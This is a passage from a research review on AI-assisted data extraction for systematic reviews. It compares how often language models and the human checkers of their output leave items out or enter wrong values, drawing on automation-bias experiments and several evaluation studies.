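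Scoring by case also complicates these results, because a reader who calls a woman back over a false mark counts as correct even if the reader missed the real cancer elsewhere on the film. This could partly explain why the computer's marks lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points on cancers marked in the wrong place but by 25 points on cancers with no mark. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) later compared analysis by lesion with analysis by case in *CAD in mammography*. A study of checkers that recorded only whether each paper's form was finally "acceptable" would have the same problem.

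### Reviewing text that a model has drafted

In the experiments above, the machine produced warnings, instructions or marks. An extraction form is closer to a draft, which the person has to compare with a source and correct.

Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients, with mistakes planted in them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found only about 25% to 33% of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. This is the most direct evidence against the claim, because the same physicians looked for both kinds of mistake in the same sort of text. It contradicts the first half of the claim as well as the second, since the physicians missed about two thirds or more of the factual errors.

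The result may not apply directly to data extraction. Fox and colleagues, who studied clinical notes, call the comparison only indicative because the task and the texts differ from theirs. No protocol lists what a reply to a patient must contain, so a physician has to judge what is missing. A checker who uses a list of planned outcomes should find omissions more easily than the physicians did. Numbers may also be easier to verify than statements in a message, because a checker can compare 6.9 with a cell in a table. If so, wrong values would be easier to catch in extraction than factual errors were in the replies, and the gap that the claim predicts might reappear.

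Fox and colleagues also give a small example of why omissions are hard to judge. They asked a physician, who was one of the paper's authors, to decide whether ten alleged omissions from clinical notes were real. For eight of them, the physician saw only the part of the note that dealt with the point in question. The physician declined to judge two cases, both among these eight, and commented on one that more of the note was needed. Similarly, a short extract can prove that a study reported a value, but confirming a "not reported" entry on an extraction form requires the whole document.

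Other work on clinical notes is more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a narrative review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. It also cites simulation studies in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. However, a clinician who edits a note of their own consultation remembers what the patient said, while someone checking an extraction has usually never seen the paper before.

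The same review suggests that omissions may be especially hard to identify, but the 63.6% and 7.8% figures cannot show whether this is true because they do not separate omissions from other errors.

### Comparing the experiments

The table below gives error rates. "With" means with a machine that failed in the way described, and "without" means the control condition. A dash means there was no control figure. The figures for Alberdi and colleagues cover cancers with no mark and healthy films with false marks. The figures for AI-drafted replies come from Fox and colleagues' account of the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

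| Experiment | Participants | Omission errors: with / without | Rise (points) | Commission errors: with / without | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students flying alone | 80 students | 41% / 3% | 38 | 65% / impossible | 65 |
| Skitka, one- and two-person crews | 144 students | 31% / – | – | 54% / impossible | 54 |
| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing | 120 medical students | 77.8% / 49.1% | 28.7 | 64.3% / 7.4% | 56.9 |
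| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 39 film readers | 79% / 54% | 25 | 8% / 13% | −5 |
| Fox and colleagues on AI-drafted replies | Physicians | About 67–75% / – | – | About 67–75% / – | – |

Neither omission nor commission errors were consistently more common. Omission errors were more common in the prescribing and mammogram experiments, less common in both flight experiments and about equally common among the physicians. Error rates also depend on how hard the researchers made the planted problems, which is why students working without help missed 3% of unannounced gauge events while experienced film readers missed 54% of the unmarked cancers.

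Omission errors increased more consistently over the control than commission errors did. In all three experiments that allow the comparison, people with a machine missed more of the problems it failed to point out than people without one did, by 25 to 38 percentage points. The change in commission errors ranged from a 65-point increase in the flight simulator to a small decrease with mammograms. A machine's failure to point out a problem seems to mislead people fairly reliably, while its false statements seem to mislead them only if they have reason to believe them. This pattern comes from only three experiments on three different tasks, so it still needs testing.

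The experiments support a weaker statement than the original claim. People who rely on a machine miss the things it missed more often than they would have without it, but this does not mean that they catch its false statements. In the flight and prescribing experiments, they accepted more than half of the false statements, even though a reliable way to check was on the same screen or one click away.

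Reviewing AI-drafted replies is probably the closest of these tasks to checking an extraction form, because the reviewer judges a finished text that can be wrong in one place and incomplete in another. But Fox and colleagues give no figure for physicians who wrote their own replies, so their experiment cannot show how much of the failure comes from relying on the draft. The mammogram study has a control group, and its readers had the full source in front of them, as a checker does. However, the computer's marks point to places on a film without recording any result, so the study cannot show how people treat a wrong number. Irons, Cooper and colleagues used the most relevant materials, answers that a model had extracted from articles, but they planted no omissions, so their experiment cannot compare the two kinds of error.

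The rate of planted failures also matters. The flight aid failed on 12% of events and announced the rest correctly, much like a good extraction model. In the mammogram study, the software missed two thirds of the cancers, far more than in the trial the readers knew about. Someone checking an extraction model that leaves out most outcomes might become suspicious after a few papers, or might not notice, like the readers who thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

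## What extraction models leave out and what they get wrong

How a checker comes to treat a machine depends partly on the errors the machine makes. Researchers can count an extraction model's errors by running it on papers that people have already extracted and comparing its uncorrected output with theirs. This can produce separate counts of missing and wrong items, but many evaluations combine the two. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, searched for evaluations up to January 2025 and found five that covered data extraction, none of a model newer than GPT-4o. Error rates ranged from 4% to 31%, with a median of 14%, but each rate combined all kinds of error.

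### Tests in which most errors were omissions

Li and colleagues provide the largest count of errors by type. In April 2025 they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini the full text of 58 randomized trials from six published meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. People had extracted data from the same trials by hand, recording only the measurements that the meta-analyses had used. Across all models and prompts, the researchers counted about 22,200 errors. Missing items made up 87.8% of them and wrong values 10.3%. The rest were entries that were too vague or had the wrong unit.

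Recall depended heavily on the type of data. Across models and prompts, it ranged from 52% to 84% for basic study information, such as the year and the eligibility criteria, and from 21% to 76% for statistical results, the numbers that a meta-analysis pools. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest of the three models, found about 16% of the statistical results in one of the six meta-analyses. Precision for statistical results was typically above 75% even where recall was this low. Many of the wrong values were real figures from the wrong place. One entry gave the control group's size as 32 instead of 17, and another gave the share of men in the whole trial instead of the share in the treated group.

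Kharawala and colleagues found far fewer errors, but omissions again outnumbered wrong values. Their preprint covers 51,352 data points extracted with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Completeness ranged from 85% to 98%, with a median of 92%, while accuracy ranged from 98% to 100%, with a median of 100%. Only two variables had an accuracy below 90%. At the median rates, a form that should hold 100 items would be missing eight and contain almost no wrong ones.

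These two studies used different prompts as well as different models. Li and colleagues began with a general prompt that asked for the relevant study characteristics and outcomes, while the example prompt from Kharawala and colleagues defines each variable. A model given a list of what to find should miss less, so the prompts probably explain some of the difference in recall.

Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, configured a version of ChatGPT for extraction, which they describe as based on GPT-3.5. They tested it on 20 studies from two reviews, one on methods for tracking substance use and one on wellbeing programmes for people in helping professions. The model's most common error was to enter "not specified" when the study's paper contained the information. It rarely invented content. When it gave wrong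 information, it had usually taken it from another part of the paper, for example by reporting the sample at the start of the study as the sample at follow-up. Sercombe and colleagues did not count each type of error, so their test suggests that omissions were the most common but does not show by how much.

Two tests of Elicit show another form of omission, in which the field is filled but the entry is incomplete. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) ran it on 20 trials in August and September 2024 and compared seven fields per trial with summaries that people had written for a nursing website. Of the 140 entries, 64 (45.7%) lacked something important and six (4.3%) differed from the human version or were wrong. The entry for the intervention's effects was incomplete in 19 of the 20 trials. Bianchi and colleagues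 caution that some of these gaps may reflect different choices about what to include, since the human summaries were not written for a particular meta-analysis.

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, ran Elicit and GPT-4o on 30 articles in July 2024. They asked each tool for each article's population, its study design and one variable specific to the review. Of Elicit's 90 answers, six were incomplete and four contained wrong data. GPT-4o left something out in 11 answers, including two in which it found nothing, and gave wrong data in three. Elicit never returned an empty answer, which is consistent with the fisheries test.

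### Tests in which wrong items were more common

The clearest exception is the health-economics case study *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, published in August 2026. The researchers used Smart Tags, a feature of the commercial review platform Nested Knowledge, to extract data on the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. Wrong items outnumbered missing ones (13.4% against 7.9%), though counting incomplete entries with the missing ones closed the gap.

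The balance also varied with the type of data. For patient characteristics, 17.9% of items were missing and 8.9% were wrong. For costs, 25.4% of items were wrong, and in one study more than half were. The researchers found no invented data, so the wrong figures came from misreading or misplacing real ones. A paper on the cost of cancer care may report several similar amounts, such as costs per month, per patient and per hospital stay, which are easy to confuse. The same paper may mention the patients' characteristics only in passing, where they are easy to miss.

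The researchers also gave Smart Tags a prompt for every variable in an earlier manual review. The model therefore did not have to identify which outcomes the review needed, and could fail only by finding nothing or finding the wrong thing.

In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, GPT-4o also gave false information more often than it left information out. In May 2024, days after the model's release, two researchers separately asked it 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. Of the 484 answers, 447 (92.4%) were satisfactory, 25 (5.2%) contained false information and 12 (2.5%) lacked some or all of the information the researchers wanted.

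The researchers first asked the model whether the study collected the data and requested details only if it did, but the model still sometimes supplied false answers for items that the paper had not reported. Its answers in the two sessions agreed for 98.2% of reported items but only 77.2% of unreported ones.

A value on the form that has no source in the paper is the reverse of a false "not reported". A checker working from the form to the paper will at least reach the value and look for its source. But to be sure that a plausible figure has no source, the checker has to search the paper as widely as they would for an adverse-event table that the form marks as "not reported".

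### Models from late 2025

Developers have since replaced the models used in the tests above, and newer models do much better when researchers name the item they want. In *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025, along with a purpose-built system called MedNuggetizer. The systems were given papers on two urine tests for bladder cancer and had to find four counts for each test in each paper: people with cancer whom the test detected or missed, and people without cancer whom it cleared or wrongly flagged.

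Eleven of these four-number tables could be recovered from the papers, and each system tried each table 20 times. All four numbers were right in 836 of the 880 attempts (95%). Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate (97%) and Gemini 3 Pro the lowest (91%). Another five tables could not be recovered from the papers, and the systems had instructions to answer "Not derivable" in such cases. They gave numbers in only one of 400 attempts at these tables.

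The 44 failures probably include both omissions and wrong values. The study's supplement reports how far the accuracy measures calculated from each system's counts differed from the true ones. In 17 of the failures, all four counts were wrong, yet the reported difference was zero. Most likely, the system had answered "Not derivable" and so left no counts to calculate with. If so, these were false "not reported" entries. The other 27 failures all came from one publication and included wrong numbers.

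Four people with clinical training also extracted the same tables, working independently and without reconciling their differences. They got only 23 of 44 completely right. Sercombe and colleagues cite an older study in which 87 human reviewers had error rates of 28% to 31%. Dual independent extraction exists because one person's work is often this unreliable, and a model's faults should be judged against human ones.

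*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, published in April 2026, covers a wider range of data. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young people, with 48 fields per study. We can work out each model's results from the paper's breakdown of how often the two models agreed:

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
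|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 328 (85.4%) | 31 (8.1%) | 25 (6.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 326 (84.9%) | 37 (9.6%) | 21 (5.5%) |

Most partly correct entries lacked a detail, so omissions were again somewhat more common than wrong entries, but by a much smaller margin than Li and colleagues found. A field counted as fully correct only if it had every average and every measure of spread that the human version did. The "incorrect" category probably contains some omissions too, because it covers any answer that did not match the human version, which would include a false "not reported". The paper states that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but its breakdown adds up to 339 (88.3%).

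The low recall that Li and colleagues measured is therefore probably out of date for items that a form names and a paper reports clearly. Models newer than those in these two tests are unlikely to do worse. But both tests used fixed fields, so a model could not miss an outcome by failing to create an entry for it. In the migraine example, the tests show that a late-2025 model would probably find the quality-of-life score if the form had a block for it, but not how often the model would add that block unprompted.

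### How the form and the prompt change the balance

Li and colleagues rewrote the general prompt for each meta-analysis to list the outcomes the model should focus on. The prompt for the bone studies, for example, listed bone density at three sites and four blood markers of bone turnover. Recall rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and precision fell by only 0.8.

This suggests that many of the omissions under the general prompt happened because it did not specify which measurements the review needed. The human reference contained only the measurements that each meta-analysis had used. A person with the same instructions would also have left some out.

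When the researchers instead gave a model its own output and asked it to look for errors and revise, recall rose by only 1.8 points. This fits Fox and colleagues' argument about clinical notes that asking whether anything is missing gives a model little to check. A protocol that lists the outcomes would make a better prompt than an instruction to be thorough.

Early versions of Sercombe and colleagues' extraction method did badly on statistical results. They got better results by extracting these separately and adding instructions to read the tables, but the model still agreed with the human reviewers on only 77.5% of the statistical fields, compared with about 90% or more for the characteristics of the studies and participants.

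Even when every item is named, a model can still omit one by entering "not reported". Whether it does so too often or too rarely depends partly on the instructions about uncertainty. Kravchuk and colleagues told the systems to use only counts that the paper stated explicitly, and to answer "Not derivable" for the whole table if any of its four counts was uncertain. If a paper gives only three counts, a system that follows this rule leaves out all of them.

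They then tried a more permissive prompt, which let ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro calculate missing counts from reported percentages and totals. For example, if a paper reported that a test detected 80% of cancers and that 50 participants had cancer, a model could work out that the test detected 40 and missed 10. In three runs each, all three models got every recoverable table right (99 out of 99).

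Under the permissive prompt, the three models tried to reconstruct the numbers in 22 of 36 attempts on four tables that the researchers considered ambiguous. Five of these reconstructions were internally inconsistent. Under the strict prompt, the models had almost never offered numbers for these tables. The permissive prompt therefore reduced the risk of a false "not reported" and increased the risk of an unsupported value, but there were too few permissive runs to say by how much.

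A review team has to choose between these risks. Kravchuk and colleagues preferred the strict prompt for their main test because a plausible but unsupported count can distort the result and is hard to detect without checking the paper. That makes sense if somebody follows up every "Not derivable", but otherwise the strict prompt leaves out results that could have been recovered.

### How scoring rules change the balance

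Researchers can get quite different results from the same output, depending on how they score it. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it lacked only one data point, because a person who had already extracted the article could easily confirm it. If an answer lacked more than one, they counted it as a false positive, a label that usually means a wrong value. Under these rules, Elicit scored 92% for both precision and recall, so there seems to be no gap between the two to explain.

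The counts look different if an answer must be complete to count towards recall and must contain nothing wrong to count towards precision:

Elicit: recall = 80 / 90 = 89%, precision = 86 / 90 = 96%

GPT-4o: recall = 76 / 90 = 84%, precision = 85 / 88 = 97%

(GPT-4o's precision is out of 88 because it found nothing in two cases.) Elicit's gap between precision and recall grows from zero to seven points, and GPT-4o's grows from two points to 12. The published scores suit the use Helms Andersen and colleagues had in mind, in which a person has extracted everything separately. They are less suitable for a workflow in which a person only checks the model's form, because the checker may never find a data point the model missed.

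The study of fall prevention classed an answer as "false" if it contained any false information on the question, even if it also left something out. This rule counts mixed errors as wrong rather than missing. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, which compares a model's extractions for public health reviews with published data, uses a cleaner scheme, with separate labels for missing data, "not stated in article" and hallucination.

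The table below shows the counts. The percentages have different bases, so they are best used to compare missing and wrong items within a row.

| Test | Model and date | Missing or incomplete | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3, GPT-4o-mini, April 2025 | 87.8% of errors | 12.2% of errors |
| Kharawala and colleagues | o3-mini, 2026 preprint | 8% of needed items (median) | 0% of extracted items (median) |
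| Bianchi and colleagues | Elicit, August to September 2024 | 45.7% | 4.3% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | Elicit, July 2024 | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | GPT-4o, July 2024 | 12.2% | 3.3% |
| *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* | GPT-5.2, published April 2026 | 8.1% | 6.5% |
| *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* | Gemini 3 Pro, published April 2026 | 9.6% | 5.5% |
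| *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* | Nested Knowledge Smart Tags, published August 2026 | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2.5% | 5.2% |

The human reference can also be wrong. In one of the reviews used by Sercombe and colleagues, the model was right and the human reviewer wrong in 14 fields, or 3.25% of the total. Bianchi and colleagues found that, in 29.3% of entries, Elicit gave correct information missing from the human summary. Such gaps in the reference hide a model's omissions and can lower the model's measured precision, because a correct item missing from the reference may be counted as wrong.

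Many researchers now use a model to score extractions, which adds another source of error. Li and colleagues used Gemini, one of the models they were testing, but showed it only the extracted and reference values, without saying which model had produced the extraction. Its labels matched those of human reviewers for 96% of a sample of 900 fields. But because Gemini did not see the papers, it could not recognise a correct value that differed from the reference. *EviSearch* (2026), which describes a system for extracting evidence from clinical trials, used Claude Opus 5 to grade the output against a written rubric, and lists this as a limitation, along with having tested a single disease area.

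According to *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, most evaluations have tested one model, used a small set of papers or run the extraction only once. A single run makes omissions especially hard to count, because it cannot show whether a model misses an item every time or only sometimes.

### Which items go missing

Extraction models omit results more often than they omit descriptions of the study. Li and colleagues, Sercombe and colleagues, and Bianchi and colleagues all found this with different tools and reference sets, and Helms Andersen and colleagues found most errors in the variable specific to each review. Missing results are a bigger problem than missing details such as a trial's country, because reviewers cannot pool effects they do not have.

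The rule has exceptions. In the health-economics study, patient characteristics were missing most often. In the study of knee surgery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 86% of outcome fields fully right but only 69% of the fields about the second operation. These harder fields all seem to involve information that is spread over several sentences or has many parts. Li and colleagues likewise found that models struggled with population characteristics, which authors describe in varied wording and often in the middle of a paragraph.

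Where a paper puts a result also affects how well models extract it. Sercombe and colleagues had to prompt their model to read tables thoroughly, and Elicit could not read figures when Bianchi and colleagues tested it. Helms Andersen and colleagues found that most of the errors only Elicit made involved tables, while most of those only GPT-4o made involved running text. The two tools made the same mistake only once, when both left out the change scores from one trial. Developers have since improved how models read tables, so this probably causes fewer omissions now.

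There is less evidence on adverse events. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* cites a test of GPT-4o on trials in internal medicine and oncology. The model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, often exceeded 0.85, but they ranged from 0.22 to 0.50 for the more complex data on efficacy and adverse events. A low F1 score can come from missing items, wrong items or both, so these scores don't show that the model left adverse events out.

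Omissions may not be random. Kharawala and colleagues found that extraction was less complete for studies with multiple subgroups, a high density of data or non-significant findings. Random omissions would reduce the amount of evidence without biasing it, but if models tend to drop results that show no clear effect, the remaining results will make treatments look better than they are.

This finding describes studies, not individual results, so a study with non-significant findings could lose items of every kind, including significant ones. The three features also tend to occur together. A trial that reports twelve subgroups has a lot of data, and many of its subgroup results will be non-significant because each subgroup contains few people. All three features may reflect the same problem, that the model has more to extract from these papers.

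It is still plausible that null results go missing more often, because authors commonly give a significant effect with its size and confidence interval but mention a non-significant one only in a clause such as "pain did not differ between groups (*p* = 0.41)". Sercombe and colleagues found that many of the false "not specified" entries occurred where papers sometimes gave only a *p*-value instead of the effect size that the form required. The model is partly right in these cases, because the paper does not report the effect size. But the form then omits that the authors measured the outcome and found no clear difference, and a reviewer who knew this could ask them for the numbers.

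Omissions and errors depend partly on the paper and partly on chance. Of the 44 failures that Kravchuk and colleagues recorded, 28 came from one publication, so failures cluster in difficult papers. But on the same paper, a system often succeeded in one run and failed in the next. In 20 attempts at one table, ChatGPT-5.2 missed it six times and got it right 14 times. Running a model again may recover an item it skipped by chance, but it will help less with an item reported in a form the model regularly skips.

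There is reasonable evidence that models omit data more often for subgroups and in crowded papers, and suggestive evidence that they omit null results more often. To test the second claim, researchers would have to sort every missing item by whether the paper reported the result as significant, then compare the omission rates for significant and non-significant results within the same papers.

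## What is still missing after a person has checked the machine's work

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on how many omissions and wrong values remain after a person checks a model's work. It reports a comparison run within six systematic reviews that were in progress.

### Six live reviews

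The reviews covered topics from nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery to support for bereaved people. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) reports that each review team listed the data it needed, and two groups then extracted those data separately. In the human-only arm, one investigator extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI-assisted arm, investigators wrote prompts, a version of Claude extracted the data, and a person checked them. The checker in each arm was supposed to look for missing items as well as wrong ones. Neither arm used dual independent extraction.

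Adjudicators who did not know which arm had produced which data then compared the two sets. Wherever the sets differed, the first adjudicator read the article, decided which set was wrong and rated the error's severity. A second adjudicator reviewed these decisions, and a third settled disagreements. A major error was one that could lead to a false conclusion if left uncorrected.

The comparison covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In the table below, sensitivity means recall and positive predictive value means precision.

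| Measure | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

Missed items were the most common error in both arms. The AI-assisted arm did slightly better on every measure, but the differences are less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. Those intervals are as narrow as they would be if the 9,341 items were independent, but items from the same paper share its layout and quality of reporting, and more than a third of the items (3,265) came from seven studies of behavioural counselling.

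Error rates also differed far more between reviews than between the two methods. In the first two reviews to finish, the AI-assisted arm made errors in 5.5% and 13.6% of items, and the human-only arm in 6.5% and 15.4%. Time varied too, and the median time per study in the nerve block review was 60 minutes without Claude and 85 minutes with it.

### The same errors from two different checkers

Of every 1,000 items that the studies reported, the AI-assisted arm extracted 894 correctly and missed 106. Those 894 were 99.2% of the values on the form, so about seven values were wrong. By the same calculation, the human-only arm missed 135 items and entered 10 wrong values.

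With Claude, then, there seem to be about 15 missing items for every wrong one. That looks like strong support for the claim that checkers overlook omissions, but the count also depends on what the machine handed to them:

Errors left = errors in the machine's output × (1 − share that the checker detects)

The table below applies this formula to two invented machines and two invented checkers, again per 1,000 reported items.

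| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the machine's output | 110 | 212 |
| Wrong in the machine's output | 70 | 14 |
| Omissions the checker detects | 4% | 50% |
| Wrong values the checker detects | 90% | 50% |
| Still missing after checking | 106 | 106 |
| Still wrong after checking | 7 | 7 |

The first checker fits the claim, catching nearly all the wrong values and almost none of the omissions. The second is equally good at catching both, and the finished form has many omissions only because the machine left so many. Nobody could tell the two scenarios apart from the finished forms alone. Both machines are realistic. The tool in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* made more wrong entries than omissions, like the first machine, while the models that Li and colleagues tested had high precision and poor recall, like the second.

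The formula also leaves out mistakes the checkers introduce. If they introduce many, the detection rate we calculate from the remaining errors will be too low.

### How the study scored wrong values

The figure of 106 also overstates the omissions, because many of those items were not missing. If all 106 had been missing, omissions would make up 94% of the errors in the AI-assisted arm (106 of 113). But in a later version of the talk, Gartlehner (2025) broke the errors down by type, and omissions made up 61% (5.5 of the 9.0 percentage points).

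The likely explanation is that a wrong value for a reported item counted against sensitivity, and only a value for an unreported item counted against positive predictive value. The talk defines recall (sensitivity) as the ability to extract the available data correctly, so a wrong value lowers it. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol that uses Gartlehner and colleagues' definitions of error severity, also scores a wrongly extracted item as a false negative. Most of the "7 wrong values" were therefore probably invented.

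The breakdown by type gives better counts, but they are not directly comparable with the counts above because they are per 1,000 items of any kind, including those a study did not report.

| Type of error | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 55 | 65 |
| Data in the wrong place | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong calculation | 7 | 9 |
| Fabricated data | 8 | 5 |
| Not classified | 2 | 12 |
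| All errors | 90 | 110 |

The last two rows come from the overall error rates. On these figures, both arms had 33 wrong values per 1,000 items, but the AI-assisted arm had fewer omissions, with 1.7 for each wrong value compared with 2.0 in the arm without Claude. Omissions therefore made up a slightly smaller share of the errors when a person checked the machine's work, whereas the claim about checkers predicts a larger share.

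The new counts also make the first scenario harder to believe. If the checkers had caught 90% of the wrong values and left 33 per 1,000 items, Claude would have had to get 330 per 1,000 wrong, or about a third. The health-economics tool, which had one of the worst records for wrong values, averaged about 134 per 1,000. If Claude had been that inaccurate, the checkers would have caught about 75% of its wrong values.

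Milder versions of both scenarios still fit. If Claude left out 60 items per 1,000 and got 130 wrong, the checkers caught 8% of the omissions and 75% of the wrong values. If it left out 80 and got 50 wrong, they caught about a third of each.

Other studies suggest that a person might catch well over 4% or 8% of omissions. Fox and colleagues cite one in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, and treat that figure as an optimistic upper bound. In an easier task, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of omitted words that a reader could detect from the report alone. In the experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions. If the checkers in the six reviews caught a quarter, Claude had left out about 73 items per 1,000, and if they caught half, it had left out 110.

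An earlier test by Gartlehner's group does not supply the missing figure for Claude's unchecked errors in the live reviews. Claude 2 extracted 160 items from ten drug trials, missed four and got two wrong. That error rate, under 4%, is lower than the 9.0% that remained after checking in the live reviews. Gartlehner notes that drug trials tend to be well reported and that data scientists took part in the test, so the live reviews were probably much harder.

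The omission counts in both arms are also probably too low, because the adjudicators went back to the articles only where the arms disagreed. If both arms overlooked an adverse-event table in a supplement, their forms matched and the omission counted as correct. This would hide about four omissions per 1,000 items (5.5% of 6.5%) if the arms missed items independently, but the real number is likely higher because an item that is hard for one reader to find is usually hard for another.

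The review teams had also defined the data items in advance, and Gartlehner's sample prompt has the model write "not reported" when it finds nothing. Many of the omissions were therefore probably false "not reported" entries in fields that the checker could see. The study provides less evidence about outcomes that had no field.

### Errors that people leave without a machine

Omissions were also the most common error in the human-only arm, so they may simply be the usual error in data extraction. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found only six studies that measured extraction errors, two of which separated omissions from inaccuracies.

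Horton and colleagues (2010) compared people with different amounts of experience, each extracting alone. The median error rate was between 24% and 28% at every level of experience. Wrong values were somewhat more common than omissions, accounting for 12 to 16 percentage points of the error rate compared with 10 to 14. Experienced people were generally faster but not significantly more accurate.

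Buscemi and colleagues (2006) used 30 randomized trials to compare two ways of involving a second person in data extraction. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, report that study's error rates as 17.7% when one person extracted and another verified, and 14.5% when two people extracted independently. In relative terms, verification left 21.7% more errors.

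Mathes and colleagues also give this relative difference by type. Verification left 52.9% more inaccuracies than dual extraction but only 6.6% more omissions. (Their text calls these risk differences, but a gap between 17.7% and 14.5% can only be 21.7% in relative terms. The text and the table also attach the same *p*-value, 0.308, to different error types.) If every error was one or the other, the figures imply roughly the following rates:

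Verification: 10.4% omissions + 7.2% inaccuracies

Dual independent extraction: 9.8% omissions + 4.7% inaccuracies

The second extraction removed about a third of the inaccuracies but hardly any of the omissions. We would expect the reverse if a verifier's main weakness were overlooking omissions, because comparing two independent forms should expose omissions above all. Perhaps both extractors tended to overlook the same things. With only 30 trials, the small difference in omissions could also be chance.

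A larger trial found almost no benefit from dual extraction. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, describes the trial, in which 26 pairs of people extracted data from 48 studies with a median of 121 items each. The error rate was 17% with either verification or dual extraction, but dual extraction took 142 minutes per study instead of about 90. Zhu and colleagues give the figures from the trial's final report as 16% for verification and 15% for dual extraction.

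In a third arm of that trial, the extractor used software to flag the source of each value in the article, and the verifier could follow the flags. The error rate was 18%, no better than without the flags.

E, Saldanha and colleagues, in *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, examined the errors that individuals in the same trial made while extracting data independently. For outcomes and results, the rates were 45% for omissions and 5% for incorrect entries. These are probably shares of all outcome items, not of the errors, because they do not add up to 100%. If so, people working alone, without a machine, left out almost half of the outcome data in the answer key. People who had written at least three published reviews had about half the odds of an error on outcome items.

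The answer key came from two investigators, and some of the 45% may reflect different views about which results to include. Even so, people seem to leave out more outcome data than any other kind, as extraction models do.

The rates in the table below are all percentages of items, but the studies defined errors differently. The figures by error type for Buscemi and colleagues are the estimates above.

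| Study | Method | Omissions | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | One person | 10–14% | 12–16% |
| E and colleagues, outcome items | One person | 45% | 5% |
| Buscemi and colleagues | One person, then a verifier | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Two people independently | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Gartlehner | One person, then a verifier | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Gartlehner | Claude, then a verifier | 5.5% | 3.3% |

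Omissions outnumber wrong values in every row except the first. Most of these rows involve no machine, so the omissions that remain in an AI-assisted extraction cannot be attributed to automation bias without further evidence. Data extraction requires finding information scattered through a long document, and people miss some of it whether or not they have help.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring the share of errors that a second look removes, although their trial also involved no machine. They had 99 graduate students in medicine and health sciences extract results from 20 randomized trials. The students extracted only four numbers from each trial: the size of each group and the number of people in each who had a particular adverse event. Pairs of students then compared their forms and discussed every disagreement.

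Before the comparison, the students had made an error in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. Afterwards, 45% and 40% still had errors, so about a third of the faulty trials had been corrected. This is a low detection rate for a check by two people who had each already read the paper, though the students were relatively inexperienced and English was not their first language. The form always had the same four boxes, so these figures don't measure how often a second person notices a result that has no box.

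### Whether a machine's draft reduces omissions

If people miss many items when they search alone, a machine could reduce omissions even if the people checking its work are inattentive. The difference between 5.5% and 6.5% in the six reviews is consistent with this, but it is small. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, found a much larger improvement in a related task, copying facts from hospital records into a research database.

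Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each filled in data for 20 patients. For ten patients, they searched the records themselves. For the other ten, they reviewed and corrected values extracted by a pipeline using Google's open model MedGemma 3, which linked the values to the source notes. They matched an experienced clinician's reference on 142 of 207 values (68%) when working by hand and 185 of 207 (89%) when correcting the model's draft. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

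Neuse and colleagues suggest that the manual reviewers made errors of omission. A reviewer under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention altogether. This explanation is sensible, since the patients had a median of 279 notes each, too many to read in nine minutes. The gain was also largest for facts scattered over several notes, such as a family history of cancer, and there was little or no gain for prominent ones such as smoking. But the study reports only overall accuracy, so it does not show directly that omissions fell.

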